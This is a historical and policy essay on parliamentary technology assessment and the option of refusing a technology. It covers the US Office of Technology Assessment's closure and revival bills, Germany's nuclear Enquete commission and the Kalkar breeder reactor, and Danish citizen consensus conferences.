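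In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber offered an explanation of why the OTA had not built a stronger following despite its good reputation. Experts who advise a president can gain influence by supporting the policies of their one employer, but those who advise Congress answer to two parties, two chambers and many competing committees. Any of these can become an enemy, and a change of majority can put last year's opponents in charge. Bimber argued that the OTA's managers adapted by committing to no side, which he called a strategy of neutrality. They set out options without recommending one and consulted people with opposing interests. On his account, they did this more to survive in a divided legislature than out of scientific habit.

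The office had defenders in Congress, although its refusal to take sides may have given nobody a strong reason to fight for it. It won a majority in the House against the wishes of the Speaker, and 45 senators voted to keep Hollings's amendment alive. But it lacked defenders who cared more about its survival than about the rest of the bill. Many of the members who had backed Houghton's plan in June must have voted in September for a budget that closed the office, because only 101 voted against that budget.

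A more partisan OTA would probably have done worse. If it had allied itself with the Democratic committee chairs throughout the 1980s, the new majority would have had a stronger motive to close it, and fewer Republicans would have objected. Neutrality seems to have protected the office from attacks on its findings, as intended, but it did little to stop a majority that could praise the work and close the office anyway.

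### Did the office close because it had considered refusal?

The office's missile defence work probably did not cause its closure. Congress closed the office eleven years after Carter's paper and seven years after the last missile defence report, and gave it more money in the meantime. Packard argued publicly that the office cost too much, duplicated other work and delivered reports late. The wish to cut Congress's own budget explains both the timing of the closure and the refusal to compromise.

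Packard also criticized the OTA for staying away from a project that perhaps should never have started. He told the House that the office had "refused to do a study" of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas and the largest science project ever to come before Congress. The country had since lost billions of dollars because the project collapsed before the machine was finished, though Packard said he could not blame the loss on the missing report. An assessment body can lose support by avoiding the question of whether to build, as well as by raising it.

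The evidence is fairly strong that refusal was not the main cause, but much weaker on whether it contributed. Members need not give their real reasons in a debate, and resentment over missile defence may have decided some votes when the margin was as close as 214 to 213. Helms's speech in 1988 and the later opposition to a revival show that this resentment lasted among some Republicans. Most likely, the missile defence reports lost the office some supporters, and it had too few left when the new majority looked for something to cut.

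The OTA met the fourth condition, read narrowly, because it raised the option of not deploying a president's favourite weapons and survived for another decade. But Congress closed it within nine months of a change of majority, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its reports. A body whose whole budget depends on a yearly vote faces this risk whatever it studies, and its managers may reasonably avoid making enemies on any subject.

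### Technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office

The 1972 Act that created the OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council.

After closing the office, Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, private scientific bodies that advise the government, but the increase soon faded. The Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members of Congress would rather have a reliable account of their options and choose for themselves.

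From 2002 Congress directed GAO to build up its own technology assessments. GAO produced 16 by 2019, fewer than one a year, whereas the OTA had issued up to 55 reports a year, according to The Scientist. In 2019, again at Congress's direction, GAO set up a dedicated science and technology office and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, close to the OTA's legal limit of 143. Packard had argued 24 years earlier that existing agencies could absorb the OTA's work, but Congress was now supporting a plan for a new staff.

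GAO offers one advantage to a team that wants to study the option of not building a technology: an unwelcome assessment is very unlikely to threaten the agency's existence, because GAO audits the whole federal government and Congress could not easily do without it. The team itself does not have that protection, since its managers could shrink it or steer it to safer topics without a vote in Congress. GAO's definition of a policy option does not help either, because read literally it takes the technology as given.

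### The attempts at revival

Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and one of two physicists then in Congress, introduced an early bill to bring the OTA back, but it did not pass. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who had defended the office in 1995 and later chaired the House Science Committee, told a hearing that it was "not likely to be coming back any time soon". He also doubted that a new office would satisfy the people who missed the old one. The SpaceNews article *Creation of a New S&T Congressional Support Body Suggested* reports his view that much of the regret was about the decisions Congress was making, not the advice it received. Better assessment may therefore not produce more refusals, because Congress can read a careful case against a technology and still vote to fund it.

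Later attempts to restore the office came closer to succeeding. In 2018 a group of Democrats led by Mark Takano of California proposed an amendment to bring it back, but the House voted it down, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019, after Democrats regained the House, it approved $6 million for the OTA, but the final budget did not include the money.

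Takano and others also tried to change the office's design. According to AIP's summary, a 2019 bill would have renamed it the Congressional Office of Technology, put more weight on rapid work and let any member request an assessment. The last two changes addressed two of the old complaints, that the office was too slow and served too few people. The bill died in committee with 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). A version introduced in 2022, with 32 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, also died in committee, according to LegiScan.

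A rival approach would give Congress an adviser instead of an assessment office. Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study its need for scientific advice, and the academy recommended strengthening the CRS and GAO and creating a congressional science and technology adviser. It did not evaluate reviving the OTA, because GAO was already building up its own assessments. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would also create an office for such an adviser.

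### The bill of October 2026 and its two-week deadline

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced the latest bill to revive the office, H.R. 10946, with three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors' statement from Rep. Don Beyer's office, names artificial intelligence among the technologies on which Congress needs independent advice. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, asked how many promising technologies Congress had failed to fund "in favor of less useful dead ends". His question at least implies that an assessment might advise against some projects, though for the sake of funding better ones.

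Will (2026) pointed out in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the sponsors had about two months left to pass the bill when they introduced it. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again.

The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of what the OTA received in 1995, in 2019 dollars. Because the 1972 Act is still in force, the office has needed only funding for the past thirty years, and a new law that provides none would leave Congress roughly where it is now.

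The bill would also require the office to answer questions within two weeks, in response to the complaint about 18-month studies. This would work well for some questions. If researchers have already tested whether a device does what its sellers claim, staff could summarise the results in two weeks, and a clear "no" might come in time to stop a purchase. The case for quick answers is stronger for AI, because an 18-month study may describe systems that developers have already replaced.

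Studying whether to refuse a technology usually takes longer. Staff have to work out what would happen without it, who would be worse off, whether other countries would go ahead, and what legal power Congress has to stop it. The 1985 missile defence report did much of this work when it compared not deploying with four levels of added defence, and no staff could have produced that comparison in two weeks. A project's supporters arrive with cost estimates and forecasts prepared over months or years. Under a short deadline, staff would have to rely on existing material, most of it from people who want to build. Refusal would then probably get a sentence or two, which fails the condition that assessors analyse it as carefully as the other options.

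The deadline need not have this effect if it applies only to quick questions and the office also does longer studies. The bill leaves room for longer studies, because it would also have the office report on emerging trends of national importance. But the staff might be scientists and engineers on leave from other jobs for up to a year, who would have to leave before an 18-month study was finished. With a small budget and a legal duty to answer every question within two weeks, managers would find it easiest to postpone the long studies.

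## The German Bundestag and the Kalkar fast breeder reactor

In 1979 the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, tried a different arrangement from the OTA's by having its own members examine the case for and against nuclear power in an Enquete commission. This is a temporary panel of members of parliament and outside experts who study a broad question and vote on recommendations. It has no formal role in handling bills, and parliament is free to ignore its advice.

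The Bundestag voted unanimously on 29 March 1979 to set up a commission on future nuclear energy policy. According to its first report, the Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980), the commission had seven members of parliament: three Christian Democrats, three Social Democrats and one Free Democrat. The parties also nominated eight experts with sharply different views. They included Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had led Germany's breeder reactor programme; a manager from an electricity company; a trade unionist; a philosopher; and a scholar from an ecological institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement.

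The OTA's founding law had implicitly allowed for the option of not building a technology. The Bundestag made that option explicit in the commission's mandate, which included describing and assessing the possibilities and consequences of giving up nuclear energy. The chairman, the Social Democrat Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked supporters of nuclear power to help design an energy supply that could do without it, and asked opponents to define, in terms engineers could use, the conditions under which they would accept it.

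### Why the breeder was contested

The Bundestag had promised the commission in December 1978, during a dispute over a reactor being built at Kalkar, near the lower Rhine. The reactor, SNR 300, was a prototype fast breeder with an electrical output of about 300 megawatts. Ordinary water-cooled reactors can use only about 1 per cent of natural uranium. A fast breeder turns much of the rest into plutonium, which is also a fuel, and can produce more fuel than it consumes. This appealed to West Germany, which imported all its uranium.

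The objections began with the plutonium, which can be used in weapons and has to be extracted from spent fuel in reprocessing plants. The reactor also used liquid sodium as its coolant. Losing sodium from the centre of the core would speed up the chain reaction, whereas losing the cooling water in an ordinary reactor slows it. If the cooling and both emergency shutdown systems failed, the reactor's power could surge and destroy the core.

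The main worry of some members of parliament was that finishing the prototype would commit the country to breeders for good, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. As a compromise, the Bundestag let construction continue but required a debate on the principle, followed by a new vote, before the reactor could start operating.

This was a stage gate, but it came very late. By the time members voted, the builders would have spent most of the money, leaving only a nearly finished power station to refuse. The commission assumed that construction would continue, so it never treated stopping work as an option.

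### Four energy paths to 2030

The commission's main analysis was a set of four "energy paths", each describing how West Germany might meet its energy needs over the next fifty years. Two used nuclear power and two did not. Staff calculated all four with the same computer model, with help from two researchers at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, where German breeder research was based.

In 1978 West Germany used 390 million tonnes of coal equivalent of energy, a standard unit for comparing fuels. Oil and gas supplied 265 million tonnes of this, and renewable sources supplied 8 million. Nuclear power stations had a capacity of 10 gigawatts. The table gives energy in millions of tonnes of coal equivalent.

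| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth before / after 2000 | 3.3% / 1.4% | 2.0% / 1.1% | 2.0% / 1.1% | 2.0% / 1.1% |
| Energy saving | current trend | strong | very strong | extreme |
| Total energy use in 2000 / 2030 | 600 / 800 | 445 / 550 | 375 / 360 | 345 / 310 |
| Oil and gas in 2030 | 250 | 130 | 130 | 65 |
| Renewable sources in 2030 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
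| Nuclear capacity in 2030 | 165 GW | 120 GW | none | none |
| of which breeders | 84 GW | 54 GW | none | none |

Path 1 met rising demand with more supply, which required building about four large nuclear power stations a year after 2000, including replacements. Paths 3 and 4 closed the last reactors by 2000 and relied on using less energy. In both, output of basic materials, such as steel and bulk chemicals, would stop growing, and buildings and machines would become far more efficient. In path 4, hydroelectric and wind power would supply about 60 per cent of electricity by 2030, and solar energy would supply 40 per cent of heating.

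The commission assumed the same household comforts in all four paths: 40 square metres of living space per person instead of 28, heating in every room, three times the use of electrical appliances, and about 30 million private cars instead of 23 million. The non-nuclear paths therefore did not depend on people accepting a lower standard of living. The commission also assumed the same economic growth in paths 2, 3 and 4, so readers could compare a nuclear future with two non-nuclear ones on equal terms.

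Staff also varied the assumptions, which gave a rough estimate of how much more oil and gas the country would burn without reactors. If path 3 allowed some ordinary reactors but no breeders, the country would burn 25 million tonnes less oil and gas in 2000 and 30 million less in 2030. The nuclear paths, like the non-nuclear ones, depended on uncertain changes in the economy. If industry did not shift away from energy-intensive production, path 1 would need 500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030 and, even with breeders, almost twice the maximum amount of uranium that the commission had set.

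The biggest gap was cost. The commission decided that it could not estimate the effects of rising energy prices or base its analysis on costs over such a long period. Readers could learn how much energy was needed but not how much money each path would cost, even though one path involved building over a hundred reactors and another involved renovating most of the country's houses.

Two of the experts, Adolf Birkhofer and Helmut Schaefer, criticised the non-nuclear paths on practical grounds. About a quarter of West German homes dated from before 1918, and builders had demolished and replaced at most 3 per cent of those between 1950 and 1972. Many old façades could not take thick insulation. Sealing houses tightly would also trap radon, a radioactive gas that building materials give off. By their estimate, cutting ventilation by just 10 per cent would expose people to more extra radiation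 than nuclear power stations did in normal operation. The commission printed these serious objections in the same report as the paths. They bear more on how quickly and how far energy use could fall than on whether large savings were possible.

### Four criteria for building and refusing

The members agreed on four criteria for judging any energy system:

- Economic viability covered cost, reliability, jobs and the ability to adapt if demand turned out higher or lower than expected.
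- International compatibility covered dependence on imports, fairness to poorer countries and the spread of weapons technology.
- Environmental compatibility covered health, accidents and lasting damage to nature.
- Social compatibility covered constitutional rights, room for personal choice, and whether later generations could still live differently.

The commission wrote that energy choices were also choices about "how (and how not) we want to live". It counted energy saving as part of an energy system, so it applied the same criteria to insulating a house as to building a reactor. Opponents of building therefore had to address the burdens of not building, including any rules this imposed on how people lived, and supporters had to address more than the price of electricity.

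The commission declined to combine the criteria into a single score. One system was clearly better than another only if it did better on all four criteria. Otherwise, how to weight them was a political judgement. The commission added that people give rare, very large accidents more weight than frequent small ones that do the same total harm. An energy system therefore had to be acceptable both for its risk, meaning probability multiplied by damage, and for the worst damage it could do. Two years later, members disagreed about Kalkar largely because of this second test.

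### Postponing the choice until 1990

Twelve of the fifteen members recommended putting off the basic decision until about 1990, when they expected the country to know how much energy it could save. Parliament could then choose among permanently expanding nuclear power with breeders, continuing with ordinary reactors only, and ending nuclear power.

According to the Bundestag report, both a future with nuclear power and one without it required work in the meantime. To keep the nuclear option open, power companies could build ordinary reactors as demand required, and engineers would continue to develop breeders and reprocessing. To keep open the option of giving up nuclear power, the government had to promote energy saving and renewable sources as strongly as possible. The commission proposed 62 measures, including stricter insulation standards, limits on cars' fuel consumption and a motorway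 speed limit. It also warned that new reactors must not interfere with serious efforts to save energy.

The commission's most useful idea for other technologies is that a government that postpones a decision while paying for only one of the options has in effect begun to choose it. If nobody insulates houses for ten years, giving up nuclear power in 1990 will look impossible, whatever its merits in 1980. The commission therefore made its date conditional on prompt action, but it could not enforce the condition. West Germany did not introduce the general speed limit, for example.

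The three Christian Democrats dissented. They wanted enough supply to meet the upper end of expected demand and about two new nuclear power stations a year until 1990, because they considered merely keeping the nuclear option open "not enough". They also opposed continuing the commission in the next parliament. Three of the experts said they agreed with the substance of this dissent but voted for the majority text because it could win broad political support. The majority of twelve therefore included people who still disagreed about nuclear power but accepted postponement as a compromise.

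In 1980 the commission met the first two conditions for serious consideration unusually well, at least for nuclear power as a whole. Parliament had asked about refusing nuclear power, and the commission's staff analyzed that option with the same model, time span and assumed household comforts as building reactors. The commission considered Kalkar more narrowly, asking only whether it would be responsible to start the finished reactor.

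### The safety studies

The argument over safety centred on the power surge, which specialists called a Bethe-Tait accident. The designers had to show that the reactor vessel and main cooling system could withstand a mechanical energy release of 370 megajoules. Scientists working on the licensing calculated that a surge would release less than 100 megajoules, but some published studies gave figures above 370, high enough that the vessel might fail.

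The members agreed that nobody could prove that every possible accident had been considered. They asked instead for two studies involving scientists from both sides. One would review the literature on large energy releases, and the other would compare the risk at Kalkar with that of Biblis B, a large water-cooled reactor already in operation. The reasoning was that if parliament accepted the risk of Biblis B, it could accept a breeder that was at least as safe.

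A new commission took over in 1981, with the same number of members of parliament as before and nine experts. The Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) describes the studies the commission received. The Karlsruhe centre reviewed the literature. The Society for Reactor Safety (GRS), a German technical organisation, did the risk comparison, and a second team, the Fast Breeder Research Group led by the physicist J. Benecke, did its own.

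The two risk studies contradicted each other. GRS found that an accident destroying the core was clearly less likely at Kalkar than a core meltdown in the water-cooled reactor. Even if the energy release exceeded the design limit, GRS expected no early deaths and less harm than in the worst case studied for the water-cooled reactor. Benecke's group estimated the chance of core destruction, the chance of exceeding the limit and the resulting harm to be orders of magnitude higher than GRS did.

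The majority relied on GRS and rejected Benecke's results as scientifically untenable. Its members argued that his group had relied too heavily on outsiders' opinions, chosen extremely pessimistic values and produced some physically inconsistent results. They also objected that the group had given no probabilities for the damage it calculated, which made it difficult to compare risks. This last objection is strong, because a study without probabilities cannot show that one reactor is riskier than another in the sense the majority was using.

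The way the commission tested the studies gives some reason for caution, though. Benecke's group delivered its work late, in two parts on 6 and 13 September 1982, which left members ten days to judge the second part before the commission's deadline of 23 September. They relied for much of their criticism on specialists from GRS and Karlsruhe, who had written the competing studies. For the literature review, the commission had questioned German and foreign scientists with different views, but it had little time to do the same for Benecke's full study.

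### The majority and the minority in 1982

The majority concluded that the risk at Kalkar was in the same range as that of ordinary reactors already operating. It recommended that the Bundestag lift its reservation, and that the operators start the reactor in stages and train their staff specifically for a breeder. Nine members signed the main statement of reasons: three Christian Democrats, the Free Democrat and five experts, including Häfele.

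Five members, including the new chairman, the Social Democrat Harald Schäfer, recommended against starting the reactor. They argued that the true probability of an accident was largely unknown, because the studies covered only technical causes and earthquakes and left out staff mistakes, sabotage, terrorism and war. They also argued that the worst possible accident would do much more damage at Kalkar than at an ordinary reactor. Finally, they objected that GRS had assessed an improved version of the reactor, not the one then going through licensing.

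The majority answered the argument about sabotage with GRS's reasoning that physical protection made a serious attack very unlikely, and that an attack could not cause a kind of accident the study had not already covered. This addresses the consequences of an attack but gives no estimate of how often one might happen. The minority was right that a comparison of probabilities was incomplete without causes such as sabotage, although nobody could have supplied reliable figures for war or terrorism.

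The deeper disagreement was about what parliament should decide. The majority asked whether the reactor was safe enough, while the minority also asked whether it was worth having. The minority pointed out that parliament had accepted ordinary reactors because their benefits justified the risk, and it wanted the same case made for Kalkar. It thought there was no such case, because the country no longer needed the reactor for its energy supply, commercial breeders were a long way off, costs had risen enormously, and Germany could keep the breeder option open without running Kalkar.

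The majority replied that financing, costs and economic viability were outside its task. This is hard to reconcile with the mandate, which asked for advice from ecological, economic, social and safety standpoints, although the majority could cite the more specific instruction to evaluate the safety studies first. The four criteria of 1980 would have let members refuse a safe reactor because it was unnecessary or too expensive, but the majority's safety-only test allowed refusal only if the reactor was more dangerous than one the country already accepted.

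Within days of the report, on 1 October 1982, the Christian Democrats took power with the Free Democrats, ending thirteen years of governments led by Social Democrats. On 3 December the Bundestag approved its research committee's recommendation by majority and so lifted the reservation, according to the commission's closing report, *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (Bundestag, 1983).

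Parliament gave its approval before it had the wider assessment it had asked for. The commission dealt with Kalkar first, in 16 of its 31 meetings. It was then supposed to compare breeders with other advanced reactors, apply the four criteria to different energy systems, and study radiation and the spread of nuclear weapons, but an early election cut the parliament short before it finished these tasks. The minority wanted a successor commission, while the majority left open how the work should continue.

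### What stopped the reactor

Even after the vote, the reactor could not start without a licence under the Atomic Energy Act from a ministry of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Kalkar lies. In 1980 the ministry had told the commission that it saw no sign that the reactor was riskier than a modern water-cooled one. But it had not yet approved the parts most important in a power surge, such as the reactor vessel, and it did not expect to have the results needed for a decision on operation before 1984.

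The builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s. By then the Social Democrats, who governed the state, had turned against the breeder, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 hardened their opposition. The state withheld the remaining permits. The federal government tried to overrule the state by issuing it instructions, and in 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld its right to do so, but the dispute had already lasted too long for the project to survive. In March 1991 the federal research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, announced the end of the project, which had cost about 7 billion marks. The reactor never received its fuel, and the site later became an amusement park.

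The immediate cause of the cancellation was the missing licence. Cost mattered too. The idle plant was expensive to maintain, and its backers had less and less reason to keep paying because uranium had stayed cheap and electricity demand had grown more slowly than the planners of the 1970s expected. Politics contributed to both problems, since a state government that wanted the reactor would probably have licensed it before the delay became so costly.

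The commission's own effect is much harder to identify. Its majority had recommended starting the reactor, and parliament had agreed, so the commission cannot have stopped it directly. The minority's arguments about need and cost held up well and may have strengthened the Social Democrats' opposition, but the party had other reasons to change its mind, above all Chernobyl.

Parliament's approval depended on a vote, so a new majority could grant it in an afternoon. But the licensing law prohibited operation by default, so officials could keep the reactor off for years by not deciding. That stopped the reactor, but at great expense. Refusal would have been far cheaper if the Bundestag had weighed need and cost in 1978, before most of the construction.

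### A permanent office for the Bundestag

An Enquete commission ends with the parliament that created it, so the work was left unfinished in 1983. In the following years the Bundestag used further commissions to study how it should assess technology, and in 1989 it decided to create a permanent body. That body, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), began work in 1990. It is the German member of the EPTA network.

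The Bundestag contracted its technology assessment to the Karlsruhe centre, which had reviewed the literature on Kalkar and is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The US Congress, by contrast, had built up its own staff of assessors at the OTA. The Bundestag's research committee decides which subjects TAB studies, based on proposals from party groups and other committees.

TAB can follow a technology across several parliamentary terms, which no Enquete commission can do. But members of parliament do not deliberate with its experts and vote on the findings. In the nuclear commission, politicians who favoured reactors had to spend a year examining a future without them and then formally take a position. A TAB report can analyse the option of not building a technology just as well, but members who dislike its conclusions do not have to read it.

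## Danish citizen panels on gene technology and food irradiation

West Germany's nuclear commission of politicians and experts debated whether to do without reactors. Denmark put similar questions to ordinary citizens. Its parliament, the Folketing, created the Danish Board of Technology by a law of June 1985, and the board held its first consensus conference in 1987. At these conferences, a panel of about fifteen citizens questions experts on a technology and then writes a joint verdict.

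The format came from the "consensus development conferences" at which expert panels in the United States had assessed medical technologies since 1977, as Hendriks (2005) recounts in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*. The Danish board put lay people on the panel instead and had experts appear as witnesses.

### How a consensus conference worked

The board chose the subject, looking for topics of current concern that it could define narrowly, that needed expert knowledge and on which attitudes were still unsettled. To find a panel, it wrote to about 1,000 randomly selected adults and picked 14 of those willing to take part, varying in age, sex, education, occupation and region. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces the board's 2002 description of this procedure. *Citizen-Based Technology Assessment?* (Sclove 1994) reports that in earlier years the board advertised in newspapers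 and asked volunteers for a one-page letter about themselves. It passed over anyone who already knew the subject well or had a stake in it.

The panel met for two weekends before the conference, with a facilitator who didn't specialize in the subject. On the first weekend, members discussed a background paper from the board and wrote the questions for the conference. The board then recruited experts to address those questions, including scientists who disagreed with one another, ethicists, and people from industry, trade unions and environmental groups. On the second weekend, the panel read the experts' written statements and could ask the board to add or drop experts.

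The conference lasted three days and was open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts gave short talks. The next morning the panel cross-examined them, then withdrew to write a document. Members often worked late into the night, looking for wording they could all accept. Where they could not agree, they described the disagreement. On the last day they read the document aloud to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions. The board sent the document, with the experts' papers, to members of parliament.

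The whole process took about six months, by Sclove's estimate, much less than a full OTA study.

### The 1987 panel and the biotechnology programme

In November 1986 the Danish education minister, Bertel Haarder, asked parliament to back the country's first state biotechnology research programme, worth 500 million kroner over four years. The proposal, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1986), lists livestock among eight research fields and sets no limit on altering animals' genes.

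The committee that examined the proposal for a biotechnology research and development programme added a limit on what the programme could fund. In its report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987), members of seven parties wrote that the programme could not support experiments that genetically manipulated humans or higher animals. It could fund work on higher animals only at the level of cells. Parliament approved the amended programme on 21 May 1987 by 103 votes to 6.

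Advocates of consensus conferences have often credited this exclusion to the panel on gene technology in industry and agriculture, which met that spring. The dates make this doubtful. In the final debate, printed in Folketinget (1987), Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialist party said that the board had only just held the conference. The committee had signed its report on 7 May, two weeks before the debate, so it may well have decided on the exclusion before the panel began writing.

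Bruun Olesen also gave the debate's only description of the panel. She said that the participants disagreed about gene technology but shared doubts about it, because scientists and industry had left so many of their questions unanswered. She opposed the programme and had reason to stress the doubts. Even so, the verdict she described is closer to postponing the technology than to rejecting it, and she did not mention a demand about animals.

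Parliament had other reasons for caution. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said the exclusion came about partly because members had had time to discuss the programme, and recalled public meetings where the thought of "fantasy animals" had frightened people. In March the environmental group Noah had written to the committee criticising cloning and a growth hormone that made cows give more milk. Parliament had also passed a gene technology law in 1986 that virtually banned the release of modified organisms (Toft 1996, *Denmark*). The panel and the exclusion most likely both grew out of public unease that had reached parliament before the conference began.

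The exclusion was a real but narrow decision not to develop something. It covered a single public programme, and the committee did not forbid companies to do the same work with their own money. Bruun Olesen thought it did not address the larger danger. The programme could still pay for research on organisms that Danish law did not allow anyone to release, and she considered it naive to expect that ban to last once the research had succeeded. She wanted a public debate and critical research before any decision on funding. Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party answered that only more research and more experts could reduce the uncertainty she complained of. She partly agreed, but pointed out that the programme reserved no money for critical research, which left the choice of questions to the minister and his advisers. Her objection was sound, and Møller conceded that he too would have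 liked money reserved for it.

The board was stronger after the dispute. Parliament put it in charge of the programme's budget for public information and technology assessment, which was 3 million kroner for the rest of 1987 and 6 million for 1988. Sclove reports that the board later subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology.

### The 1989 panel on food irradiation

Irradiation exposes food to ionising radiation, which kills bacteria and insects and slows spoilage without making the food radioactive. The IAEA Bulletin (1989), the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported early that year that an international conference had found that irradiation could reduce both food-borne disease and losses after harvest. In May, Britain's new Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) published its first briefing note, *Irradiation of food* (1989), which explained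 the underlying science.

In the same month, the Danish board and the Folketing's research committee held a conference with a lay panel at the parliament building in Copenhagen. By the usual account, the panel opposed general use of food irradiation, and parliament then restricted it to dried spices.

Danish law generally banned food irradiation at the time. The Socialist People's Party noted the ban in April 1990, in a dissent printed in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om administration af De Europæiske Fællesskabers retsakter* (1990). The party opposed a bill that gave the health minister power to apply European Community food rules, because it feared the bill would allow irradiation indirectly. Every other party on the committee supported the bill, so a year after the conference, most of the committee was willing to leave the minister a power that might one day end the ban.

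The exception for spices also matches a European rule. The European Commission proposed common legislation in 1988, and the member states argued over it for ten years. France, Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium permitted irradiation of some foods, while Germany and Sweden banned it, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear network. The compromise was a common list with one entry, for dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, notes that member states could authorise other foods nationally, so keeping to the short list was a choice each country made.

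The panel may have strengthened Danish resistance, but Germany and Sweden also refused irradiation, and Denmark might well have done so without a conference. A later law on medical tests at work is better evidence of the panels' influence. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, writes that one panel firmly opposed blood tests for job applicants and that in 1992, partly because of the conference, parliament banned them as a condition of employment. The board describes the law as a ban on gene testing for jobs and insurance.

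### Why a panel of citizens may say no

An expert office answers its client's question, which is usually about how a technology works and how to manage it. POST's note on irradiation was an example. A Danish panel wrote its own questions, so it could ask whether anybody needed the technology. Sometimes the Danish Board of Technology asked a panel directly whether to allow a technology. In 1995 it wanted a panel's view on whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all, according to its *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*.

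Citizens can also give reasons that experts usually avoid, because a lay panel has no professional neutrality to protect. The OTA could report that a missile defence would not work, but had to let members of Congress decide whether they wanted one. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals found it "entirely unacceptable" to create new kinds of pet but ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. Since the science was the same in both cases, the panel was judging purposes, as Grunwald thought people could.

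The panel members also had little to lose by raising the option of refusing a technology, although the board that had invited them did face a risk. A permanent office that offends a government has to ask it for money the following year, but the citizens went home after the third day.

Congress once considered giving the public a formal role in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment* traces the idea through successive bills. In 1967, all five members of the proposed governing board were to come from the public. That fell to seven of thirteen in 1970, four of eleven in 1971, and none in the final Act, though Congress added an advisory council. The National Academy of Engineering had argued for teams of experts who would hear the affected groups and set their own biases aside. Such a team can give a sound account of a technology's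 effects, but no member has the job of saying that the public does not want the technology.

Not every lay panel opposed the technology it considered. In March 1999, when the Folketing debated an immediate ban on gene technology in farming and food production, one speaker cited a panel that had just reported on genetically modified food (Folketinget, 1999). The panel wanted society to use the technology, but responsibly.

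### Small panels, framing and uneven influence

Fourteen people are too few to represent a country. If one Dane in ten held a certain view, about 23 per cent of randomly drawn panels of fourteen would have no member who shared it. The real panels were not random, since their members had to be willing to give up two weekends and three further days. Sclove replies that a panel only advises, that hearing fifteen informed citizens is better than hearing none, and that organisers can convene several panels on important subjects. These are good reasons to listen to a panel's reasoning, but they do little to support a claim that "the public" has rejected a technology, because another fourteen people might have decided differently.

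The organisers can also steer the result. In Denmark, the board chose the subject, wrote the background paper, selected the panel and proposed the experts. Marris and Joly ask why genetically modified food was such a common subject for these events, including Britain's first, in 1994. If the subject is "plant biotechnology", citizens will discuss its risks and may never compare it with other ways of farming. The Danish rules limited the board's influence somewhat by letting the panel set the agenda and change the list of experts. But the panel could not change the subject, and the board's paper was its introduction to the issue.

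The most damaging objection is that the panels had little influence. Heierbacher writes that the board's work often had no impact in parliament, and that its reports tended to arrive years before a decision or a few months after one. She cites a European study in which 75 per cent of members of the Folketing knew of consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 per cent of the members who knew of them, or about one member in ten overall, thought that they sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives in parliament.

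The board's defenders answer that parliament was only one of its audiences. Danish industry at first opposed the board's creation, but a representative of the Danish Council of Industry later said that a critical environment helped companies foresee objections and improve products early. That is a real benefit, but it involves improving products rather than abandoning them. On the third condition, authority to adopt a refusal, the panels depended on parliament, which could ignore them and usually did.

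### How the board lost its state funding

Parliament had created the board against the votes of the governing parties. On 1 March 1988, Parliament debated postponing a review of the founding law so that the board could continue through 1989. Haarder, giving the government's view, called the board's work not particularly impressive and wanted it closed or rebuilt quickly (Folketinget, 1988). He said he had expected something like the OTA, which he had once visited, but had got an adult education association, and Denmark already had plenty of those. He also complained that the board had given 1.2 million kroner to Noah, a group that in his view had no expertise in gene technology.

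Fischer, a Conservative, told the chamber that Denmark needed "technology promotion and not technology fear". Hilden twice asked him how the board had held back any technology, and he offered no example. Helge Sander of the Liberals, also a governing party, had doubts about the cost and the board's position, but said that being critical and sceptical had to be part of the board's job. The board survived because the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Social Liberals had a majority without the government.

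Some of these objections came up again in Washington in 1995, when opponents of the OTA, also a small office, said that it cost too much and duplicated others' work. But the Republicans who closed the OTA mostly praised its experts, while Haarder complained mainly that the Danish board supplied too little expertise. Fischer also openly linked the board to hostility towards technology, a charge that played little part in the public case against the OTA.

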